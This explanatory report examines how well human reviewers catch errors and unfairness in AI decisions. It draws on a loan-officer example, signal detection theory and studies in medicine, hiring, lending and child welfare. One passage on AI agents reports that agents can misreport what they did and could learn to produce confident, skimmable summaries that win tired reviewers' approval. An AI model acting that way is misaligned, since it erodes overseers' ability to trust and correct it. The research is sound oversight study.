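Suppose a bad loan costs the lender $10,000 and turning away a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. The model is right in 4,500 of its 5,000 approvals and 4,500 of its 5,000 refusals. The best threshold is then 0.9 for overturning an approval and 90 for overturning a refusal. An officer who followed these thresholds would readily overturn approvals but would almost never overturn a refusal. The thresholds are based only on the lender's costs, and they would change if the applicant's losses from a wrong refusal were also included.

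### What experiments have found

The lending example assumes the officer's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Experiments measure how people perform, though most report only overall accuracy or another combined score. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence from before the current generation of AI. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are directly relevant to human review.

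Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They express these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. The gain over people alone was 0.64, and the loss against the better of the two was 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does.

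People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its output made no significant difference.

In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, human review improved on the AI's accuracy in one task and reduced it in another. The experiments used the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right only 55% of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%.

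Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Signal detection theory would predict this, since people who know birds, for example, have more evidence for recognising a wrong label. This creates a difficulty for human review, because organisations often adopt AI expecting it to outperform their staff. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people end up overseeing a system meant to overcome their own imperfections.

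The average loss found in 2024 might have reflected older AI systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same researchers found another loss when they turned to generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for studies and extract results, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, with an effect size of 0.35.

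Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the estimated loss rests on much less evidence than the total suggests. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to something like a credit score. Both analyses combine very different tasks and outcomes, and neither treats a missed error as worse than a wrong override. A loss on their measures therefore does not show that a hospital should stop checking for missed bleeds.

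In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the experiments understate how well people could do. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback. When people had explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

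None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Even so, it makes sense that people cannot learn when to distrust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. A loan officer, for example, never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

Doctors may struggle to learn that an AI is wrong even when they have the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have discovered from the treatment results that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they had difficulty doing so.

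### Following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

People can lower accuracy by following the AI when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. Evidence of the first error, known as automation bias, long predates generative AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites 2004 research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

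*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience gave some protection against the wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers' accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

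The experiment shows that a confident wrong suggestion can override expertise, but it provides little evidence of how many errors such readers would catch in practice. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually poor. Real readers might learn to distrust it.

Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the two overlapped.

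*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial that had a similar result with a language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

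### Doctors and an AI that gets worse

An AI system may work well for months in everyday use and then fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether doctors would notice. The paper calls the 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with help from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in testing.

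The researchers had set the AI's answers in advance. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

In the first block, participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI, so they must have rejected many correct outputs. Even if they had all missed the AI's single error, they would have had to overturn about 9.5% of its correct answers to score 81%. That 9.5% is close to the imaginary loan officer's false-alarm rate.

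As the AI deteriorated, participants were more accurate than it was, but they still did not do well. In the last block, every output was wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, so their hit rate was also 58%. A participant who had realised that every output was wrong could have scored 100% by always giving the opposite answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

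The trial also tested cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who used it were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. These results don't support the idea that cognitive forcing helps, but they are only weak evidence that it does harm, because scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people.

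The participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's answer stayed steady throughout, so they had not become worse at hearing heart murmurs. They often answered correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's claimed accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

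The trial had limits. Participants heard recordings in a quiet room and could not examine a patient. The AI always got worse in the same order, and nobody can tell how much of the final result came from its wrong answers rather than the mismatched pictures. Half the recordings were abnormal, far more than a doctor would hear in routine screening. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make the task harder in a clinic, although a doctor there would have other information about the patient that might reveal a mistake.

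They propose two definitions of successful review: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants failed to beat the AI. From the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than the unaided group had done before seeing the AI's answers. A hospital that relied on its doctors to catch such a system's errors could therefore end up worse off than if it had never installed the system.

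### Rare errors, heavy workloads and little time

Errors become harder to find as they become rarer. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare events as they continuously watch for them. Researchers first found it by having people watch a clock hand for occasional irregular movements. In a newer task, people look at a stream of images and respond to the 10% that stay on the screen slightly longer than the others. Their detection rate drops within about three minutes.

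These tasks are far simpler than reading a loan file, so we shouldn't expect an officer's attention to fail after three minutes. But errors are similarly rare in both. If the lender's model were 99% accurate and an officer read 30 files a day, she would see a wrong output about once every three days, after agreeing with the model nearly a hundred times.

Some of the resulting decline in detection may be sensible. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that people may detect fewer events because they have become more reluctant to report them, and under signal detection theory, reluctance is the best response when errors are rare. When the model is 99% accurate and a missed error is as serious as a false alarm, the best threshold rises from 9 to 99. An officer with a d' of 1.53 who followed it would catch about one of the 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. If she kept her old criterion, she would correct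 60 errors but introduce 990 new ones. As models improve, general review for errors becomes harder to justify unless the reviewer's sensitivity also improves or a missed error would be very serious.

Volume and time pressure limit how much evidence the reviewer can gather. At ten minutes a file, 10,000 applications take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At two minutes a file, they take about 330 hours, but she will have little time to compare the payslip with the record or call an employer. Less evidence lowers sensitivity, and asking her to be stricter or more alert cannot make up for information she never had time to find. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make a similar point about medicine in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warning against relying on doctors' vigilance to keep AI safe and suggesting designs that would make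 it more effective.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer can also lose sensitivity over the years if the system does the work she once learned from. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared she is to take over when it fails.

Suppose an officer stops assessing applications herself and her d' drops from 1.53 to 1.0, while her criterion stays the same. Her hit rate falls to 49% and her false-alarm rate rises to 16%. She would leave about 1,900 errors in the original 10,000 applications, nearly twice as many as the model made alone.

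Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make it harder for reviewers to maintain both attention and skill. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or making payments. The reviewer is often also the user, who has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions and foreseeing their possible consequences. The agent can produce far more text about its plans, reasoning and tool use than she has time to read. After many requests for permission, she may stop paying attention to what she is approving, which is called approval fatigue.

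People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the mistake. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they have done. And by the time anyone notices an error, such as a deleted database, it may be impossible to undo.

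Poor review can then affect the system. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position using other people's research, some of it preliminary. Their evidence that AI use weakens critical thinking includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, a different task from reviewing an agent. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but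 only studies that follow reviewers over time could show how much skill reviewers lose.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people judge fewer requests, and presenting related actions together so that reviewers can see their combined effect. They want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also recommend having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, a technique that did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues think it might still be worth the extra time because it could preserve diagnostic skill. Their trial could not test that, since each participant classified only 40 recordings.

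## Noticing unfair outputs

A loan officer checking for unfairness reads the same files as one checking for mistakes, but looks for different things. Even if the payslip matches the record and the model's estimate is reasonable, the refusal can still be unjust because of the reason behind it or a circumstance it leaves out.

### What one file can show

An officer can sometimes find an improper reason for a decision in a single file. If the system lists the factors behind an applicant's score and they include "female: −12 points", the officer can object without opening another file. Otherwise, the officer may be able to change the applicant's recorded sex, run the model again and see whether the refusal becomes an approval.

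A file can also show a circumstance that the model didn't take into account. Suppose an applicant missed two payments while he was in hospital and has paid on time ever since. The model has a field for missed payments but none for hospital stays, so only the officer who reads his letter will know why he missed them. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, describes front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies working alongside banks' automated models for reasons like this. It argues that real situations are often too complex for the models alone.

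Proxies are harder to judge. A proxy is a fact that tends to go with membership of a group, as a person's address may go with their race. A career break can be a proxy for sex if women take more of them than men. If the officer sees that a career break lowered an applicant's score, she may suspect that the score is unfair, but she would need many files to find out how much more common breaks are among women and whether people who take them default more often.

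What the officer notices also depends on how the deployer presents the case. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues and warn that a poorly designed interface or too little time can keep people from detecting them. If the officer's screen shows only a score and a recommended decision, she may never learn about the career break or the letter.

### When people disagree about what is unfair

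Langer and colleagues extend signal detection theory to unfairness by treating an unfair output as the signal. A hit is an unfair output the reviewer recognises, and a false alarm is a fair output she reports as unfair. An officer who does not know that the model penalises career breaks has low sensitivity to that kind of unfairness.

To calculate either rate, someone has to decide which outputs were unfair. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 refusals. The model lowered the scores of 100 applicants because they had taken a career break to look after children, and of another 100 because they had taken one to travel. The other 800 had not taken a career break. She overturns 70 of the childcare refusals, 10 of the travel refusals and 40 of the rest. If nothing else about the refusals was unfair, her performance depends on the standard the lender applies to career breaks.

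| Standard | Unfair refusals | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising a childcare break is unfair | 100 | 70% | 5.6% | 2.12 |
| Penalising any break is unfair | 200 | 40% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Penalising breaks is fair if they predict default, and they do | 0 | – | 12% | – |

Her decisions are the same in every row, but she recognises unfairness well by the first standard, and all 120 of her overrides are mistakes by the last.

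The lender could ask a panel to label the refusals as fair or unfair and treat the majority's view as the truth. This would show how often the officer agreed with the panel, but a refused applicant who thought the panel was wrong would have no reason to accept that as a measure of fairness. The problem is smaller where people largely agree on what is unfair. Few would defend taking 12 points off a woman's score because she is a woman, so a lender could plant such cases among the officer's files and count how many she caught.

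### A gap that no single file contains

The lender's model approves 91% of qualified applicants in group A and 81% in group B. To work out how many files she needs to detect that gap reliably, an analyst must first choose two probabilities. At 5% significance, she would wrongly report a gap 5% of the time if the two groups had the same approval rate. With 80% power, she would detect a real gap of this size 80% of the time.

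Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two approval rates and p̄ for their average, the number of qualified files she needs from each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations for 5% significance and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.91, p₂ = 0.81 and p̄ = 0.86, the first term in the square brackets is 0.962 and the second is 0.409. The square of their sum is about 1.88. Dividing by 0.10², or 0.01, gives 188 files per group. For a gap half as large, with approval rates of 91% and 86%, she would need about 638 per group.

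An officer who reads files one at a time would get a misleading impression long before she reached those numbers. At 30 files a day, she would see about 150 in a week, including around six wrong refusals from group A and one or two from group B. Going by these cases, she would conclude that the model mostly wrongs group A. Group A has more wrong refusals only because it submits nine times as many applications. To see that qualified applicants from group B are wrongly refused at a higher rate, she would also have to count the qualified applicants whom the model approved, and nothing in their files would give her a reason to notice them.

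Small samples would mislead her too. If she compared 20 qualified applicants from each group, then about a quarter of the time the group B sample would contain no more wrong refusals than the group A sample.

She could keep a tally. Group A's files are so plentiful that she could count nine times as many qualified files from group A as from group B, and she would then need only about 92 from group B. At 30 applications a day, she would reach that number in about three months. But she would have to know each applicant's group, which the lender may not record. She would also have to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law in Europe, lists gaps in the data needed to measure bias as one of the open challenges for those bodies.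 It also calls algorithmic discrimination "unintuitive and remote", which fits the officer's position.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

In the largest experiment on whether professionals prevent discrimination by an AI, participants saw the AI's improper reasons on the screen. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran it in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design and main results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and give a longer account in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

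The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 tokens, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

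The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and those in banking earned more if the borrower had repaid more. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Each AI graded applicants overall and on each characteristic it used. The generic AI's screen could show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

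Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the preference for women. The generic AI strongly favoured men and moved participants' choices towards men, though the two accounts differ on how far. The conference paper reports that the preference for women became a preference for men. The longer report's summary also describes this reversal, but one passage of its analysis reports only that discrimination against men decreased, and its breakdown shows the reversal among male participants. The generic AI also favoured Germans, and participants who used it chose Italians less often. The fair AI did not reduce the nationality bias, and German participants still favoured Germans although the AI gave them no reason to.

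Participants paid little attention to either AI. Even when an AI's grades favored one applicant as strongly as possible, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one and, despite the warning, rated the two as equally fair. Ignoring the AI cost them money. Bankers without AI chose borrowers who repaid 109 tokens on average, hardly better than picking at random. Borrowers chosen by the fair AI would have repaid 115 and those chosen by the generic AI 120, although the researchers caution that they had no separate data to test the models on.

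Advice that people mostly disregard can still change how groups fare. Suppose it raised the chance of choosing the man by five percentage points in every pair of a man and a woman. Even if all 12 pairs were like that, the average participant would change fewer than one choice and could not detect the shift by reviewing her own decisions. It would be easy to measure across hundreds of participants.

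### What the professionals said about their employers

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with seven of them. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they generally put the company first. One asked whose perspective he was supposed to take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some interviewees would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

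In the survey, 71% of the professionals said their company had a diversity policy, and most of these thought it worked well. But most interviewees did not know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

We cannot tell from thirteen volunteers how common these views are, but the views may explain why seeing an improper reason on the screen made so little difference. A banker can notice that an AI marks women down and still go along with it if she thinks her job is to find the borrowers who repay most and the AI seems good at that. Better training in recognising bias would not change how she understands her job, but her employer could do so by telling her that she must not use sex as a reason even when it predicts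 repayment.

The experiment greatly simplifies lending and hiring. The job was five minutes of adding numbers and the loan was €4.30, so nobody's livelihood was at stake. The interview score came from a questionnaire, and participants objected to the choice of characteristics and to the way the AI presented its advice. They were also choosing between applicants rather than checking finished decisions, although AlgoSoc points out that when a system only advises, its user is typically the person responsible for overseeing it. The "fair" AI was fair only in that it did not use gender or nationality, and income and education can act as proxies for both.

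### Hiring recommendations that favoured one race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in *No Thoughts Just AI* that people were much more willing to go along with a biased AI. In their University of Washington experiment, 528 people living in the United States screened résumés online for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The researchers had checked that these four had work histories of similar quality, and they signalled race through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. The fifth man was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the trial if the participant picked him. In the remaining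 trials, the participant was therefore deciding which of four similarly qualified men to leave out. This avoids most of the dispute over what counts as unfair, because nothing on the résumés could justify a consistent preference for one race.

Each participant first chose without AI, then did three more rounds, in random order, with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied preferences they had measured in real language models. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the others.

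For the well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose mostly White candidates (two White men and one other) 49% of the time. When the AI recommended only White men, the figure rose to 90%, and when it recommended only the other two candidates, it fell to 9%. With the moderate bias towards White candidates, the AI favoured them about 74% of the time, and participants adopted nearly the same bias, favouring them 75% of the time.

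Each participant saw only one severely biased screen. An unbiased AI that picked two of the four men at random would pick two of the same race one time in three, so even the most extreme screen gave a participant only weak evidence of bias. The pattern was obvious to the researchers because they could see all 1,526 completed screenings.

Familiar stereotypes may be easier to notice. Participants who said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when a severely biased AI matched the stereotype, recommending White men for well-paid jobs and other candidates for poorly paid ones. When the AI did the reverse, their choices changed by about 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people should learn about unfamiliar biases as well as common ones. But the comparison was exploratory, and people's accounts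 of what influenced them are not very reliable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much people said they had relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they had followed it.

Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened the résumés. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person associates, say, White faces with high status. Those who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. None of the direct comparisons between conditions was statistically significant, so further research is needed to confirm the effect. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions such tests as a possible part of hiring training. It also quotes one of the researchers, Aylin Caliskan, who does not want all the responsibility to fall on the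 people who use AI, since the scientists who build it know the risks.

The 90% figure comes from an AI far more biased than the language models the researchers had measured. The participants were members of the public, many with little or no hiring experience, and they earned the same whomever they chose. Since the candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter whose candidates differed in skill could weigh that difference against a biased recommendation.

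### Why people defer in one study and resist in another

In both experiments, participants in effect chose between two options, so they would have agreed with the AI 50% of the time by chance. The American participants agreed with a severely biased AI around 90% of the time, and the European professionals agreed with theirs about 55% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the Europeans had more reason to disagree. Their applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score. They had also just told the researchers which characteristics they preferred, and had seen their answers set out in a table. The Americans had four minutes to compare four similar résumés. If two candidates seem equally good, a recommendation is enough to decide between them, and accepting it is not unreasonable for someone who thinks the AI may have detected a difference they missed.

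The researchers also prepared their participants differently. The Europeans knew whether their AI used gender and nationality, while the Americans thought the study was about whether AI makes similar recommendations to people and saves time, so they had less reason to be wary. Hiring experience made no noticeable difference in the Washington study, which is evidence against the idea that the results differed because professionals trust their own judgement more than the public does. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, so we cannot say how much each matters.

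Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the results. The Commission's EU Policy Lab, which ran the European experiment, wrote in *Fair decision-making* (2024) that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it stressed instead that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it had been designed to be fair. Both descriptions can be true if overseers rarely followed either AI and followed both at the same rate.

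A person can also agree with an AI without following it. A banker who prefers German applicants will often agree with an AI that prefers them too, even if she never reads its grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but the experiment's results suggest agreement instead, since participants' stated preferences affected their choices about as strongly without AI as with it. To find out what an AI changes, researchers have to compare choices made with and without its advice. The European experiment did this with separate groups, and the Washington study had each participant choose first without AI and then with it.

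Resisting an AI therefore does not show that a reviewer is making decisions fairer. The German participants who disregarded the fair AI fell back on their own preference for Germans. A reviewer helps only if she resists unfair recommendations more than fair ones, and people in the European experiment resisted both equally. They were quite willing to disagree with the AI, but their sensitivity to unfairness was very low.

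### Whether explanations help

The European experiment gives some grounds to doubt designers' common hope that explaining each output will reveal unfair reasons to the reviewer. Everyone who used an AI saw how each characteristic had affected the grades, including gender and nationality where the AI used them. The generic AI's grades for nationality still swayed people towards Germans, although its grades for gender had only a marginal effect on their choices. Perhaps participants discounted an openly sexist reason more readily than one about nationality, or perhaps their initial preference for women offset the grades for gender. The experiment cannot show which is true, or what effect the explanations had overall, because no group used an AI without them.

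Wilson and colleagues report that explanations do not always reduce over-reliance on AI and that their effect often depends on their type, citing Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024) among the evidence. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) tested how counterfactual explanations affect people's adoption of bias from AI recommendations. They gave people biased recommendations in simulated hiring decisions, with or without explanations of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

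A counterfactual explanation could show a loan officer that a decision was unfair if it names a protected feature such as sex, as in "The model would have approved this applicant if she were a man." It is no use to her if it says "The model would have approved this applicant if she had no career break," because she still can't tell whether the model is using career breaks as a proxy for sex. The subtitle of *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) distinguishes between these protected and proxy features. If a lender removes sex from its model, the explanations lose the most recognisable sign of unfairness, but the proxies still affect decisions.

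Research on accuracy has found a similar problem. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which explanations often failed to help people judge when to rely on an AI, and sometimes made them worse at it. Explanations could make people more confident, and make the AI seem more useful, without improving their decisions. Practice may not help either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

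Another approach is to have software search for potentially unfair outputs and alert the reviewer. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes such a fairness monitor. According to the paper, an alert could at least show the reviewer that an output needs a closer look, and with experience she might learn to predict where the system is likely to treat people unfairly. A lender would have to test these expected benefits with its own officers, by checking whether the alerts led them to overturn more of the unfair refusals in particular. An officer who overturned more refusals of every kind would have changed her response bias without getting better at recognising unfairness.

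## How overrides change accuracy and group disparities

An officer who overturns many decisions, right and wrong alike, can narrow the gap between two groups without recognising a single unfair one. Let T be the share of a group's qualified applicants that the model approves. The officer overturns some of these approvals, at her false-alarm rate f, and reverses some of the wrong refusals, at her hit rate h. After her review, the share of qualified applicants who get a loan is

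T(1 − f) + (1 − T)h

The first term is the approvals she leaves alone, and the second is the refusals she reverses. Their sum simplifies to h + T(1 − h − f). If h and f are the same for both groups, the h at the start cancels when we subtract one group's share from the other's. The new gap is then the old gap times (1 − h − f).

The lender's model produces approval rates of 91% for group A and 81% for group B. With a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the loan officer narrows this gap from 10 points to 3, but her review raises total errors from 1,000 to 1,300. Group B's approval rate rises to 84.3% and group A's falls to 87.3%, so more than half of the narrowing comes from treating group A worse. Wrong refusals fall from 95 to about 79 in group B and rise from 405 to about 572 in group A.

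Because the formula adds h and f, bad overrides narrow the gap as much as good ones. An officer who overturned only 10% of wrong outputs but 60% of correct ones would also leave a gap of 3 points, with 6,300 errors. An officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to overturn each output would eliminate the gap, because every qualified applicant would have a 50% chance of a loan.

| Review | Qualified applicants approved, group A | Qualified applicants approved, group B | Gap (points) | Total errors |
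|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 81% | 10 | 1,000 |
| h = 60%, f = 10% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 3 | 1,300 |
| h = 10%, f = 60% | 37.3% | 34.3% | 3 | 6,300 |
| Coin toss (h = f = 50%) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5,000 |
| h = 60%, f = 2% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 3.8 | 580 |
| h = 60%, f = 5% in A and 15% in B | 91.9% | 80.3% | 11.6 | 936 |

A smaller gap therefore does not prove that the review is good. The officer with a 2% false-alarm rate leaves a slightly wider gap than the first officer, but she makes far fewer mistakes, and qualified applicants in both groups do better than they did without her.

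In the last row, the officer overturns correct decisions three times as often in group B as in group A. If she overturned no correct approvals, her hit rate of 60% would reduce the gap to 4 points. But her false alarms deny loans to 4.6% of qualified applicants in group A and 12.2% of those in group B, which adds 7.6 points and brings the gap to 11.6. If she errs at the same rates on refusals as on approvals, total errors still fall to 936, so a lender that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement. Errors would fall from 855 to 749 in group A but rise from 145 to 186 in group B.

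Unequal rates like these could result from selective adherence. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use this term for following an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the affected person's group. An officer who thought of group B as bad payers would question its approvals and accept its refusals. If her hit rate for group B's wrong refusals also fell to 30%, the gap would widen to 17.3 points. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed, so biased advice could strengthen a prejudice by making it look objective. Their own experiment with bankers and recruiters did not show this.

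Such gaps also exist in real systems. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examines an algorithm for bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release an arrested person until trial. In New York City, the algorithm recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to break the terms of their release, although its training data did not include race.

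In real cases, h and f are hard to measure because the right answer often stays unknown. Much of the best field evidence comes from events that happened to provide a comparison, such as a software fault, a new law or a court's shift rota.

### Child-welfare workers who received wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. It shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, but with a supervisor's approval, the worker can still decline to investigate.

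After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had made the tool miscalculate some inputs, often as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right. The rest made it possible to study how workers responded to wrong scores, which no researcher could ethically have shown them on purpose.

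The workers often compensated when the tool showed too low a score. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low, they investigated the most serious cases about as often as when the tool had marked them correctly.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of all the reports it marked as mandatory and 43% of those it marked by mistake, so they had only a modest ability to tell mistaken marks from correct ones. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing overestimates.

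De-Arteaga and colleagues used the corrected score as the standard, but that score can also be wrong about a family. Workers could also depart from it for good reasons, such as a recent investigation. Still, the results of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

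Catching these errors had little effect on racial disparities. After workers began using the tool, the share of reports they investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Workers were about equally willing to follow the mandatory marks for both groups.

### Child-welfare workers and the tool's racial gap

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported that child welfare workers in Allegheny County had greatly reduced racial disparities in the tool's decisions. The county then told the researchers that it used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases, so they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

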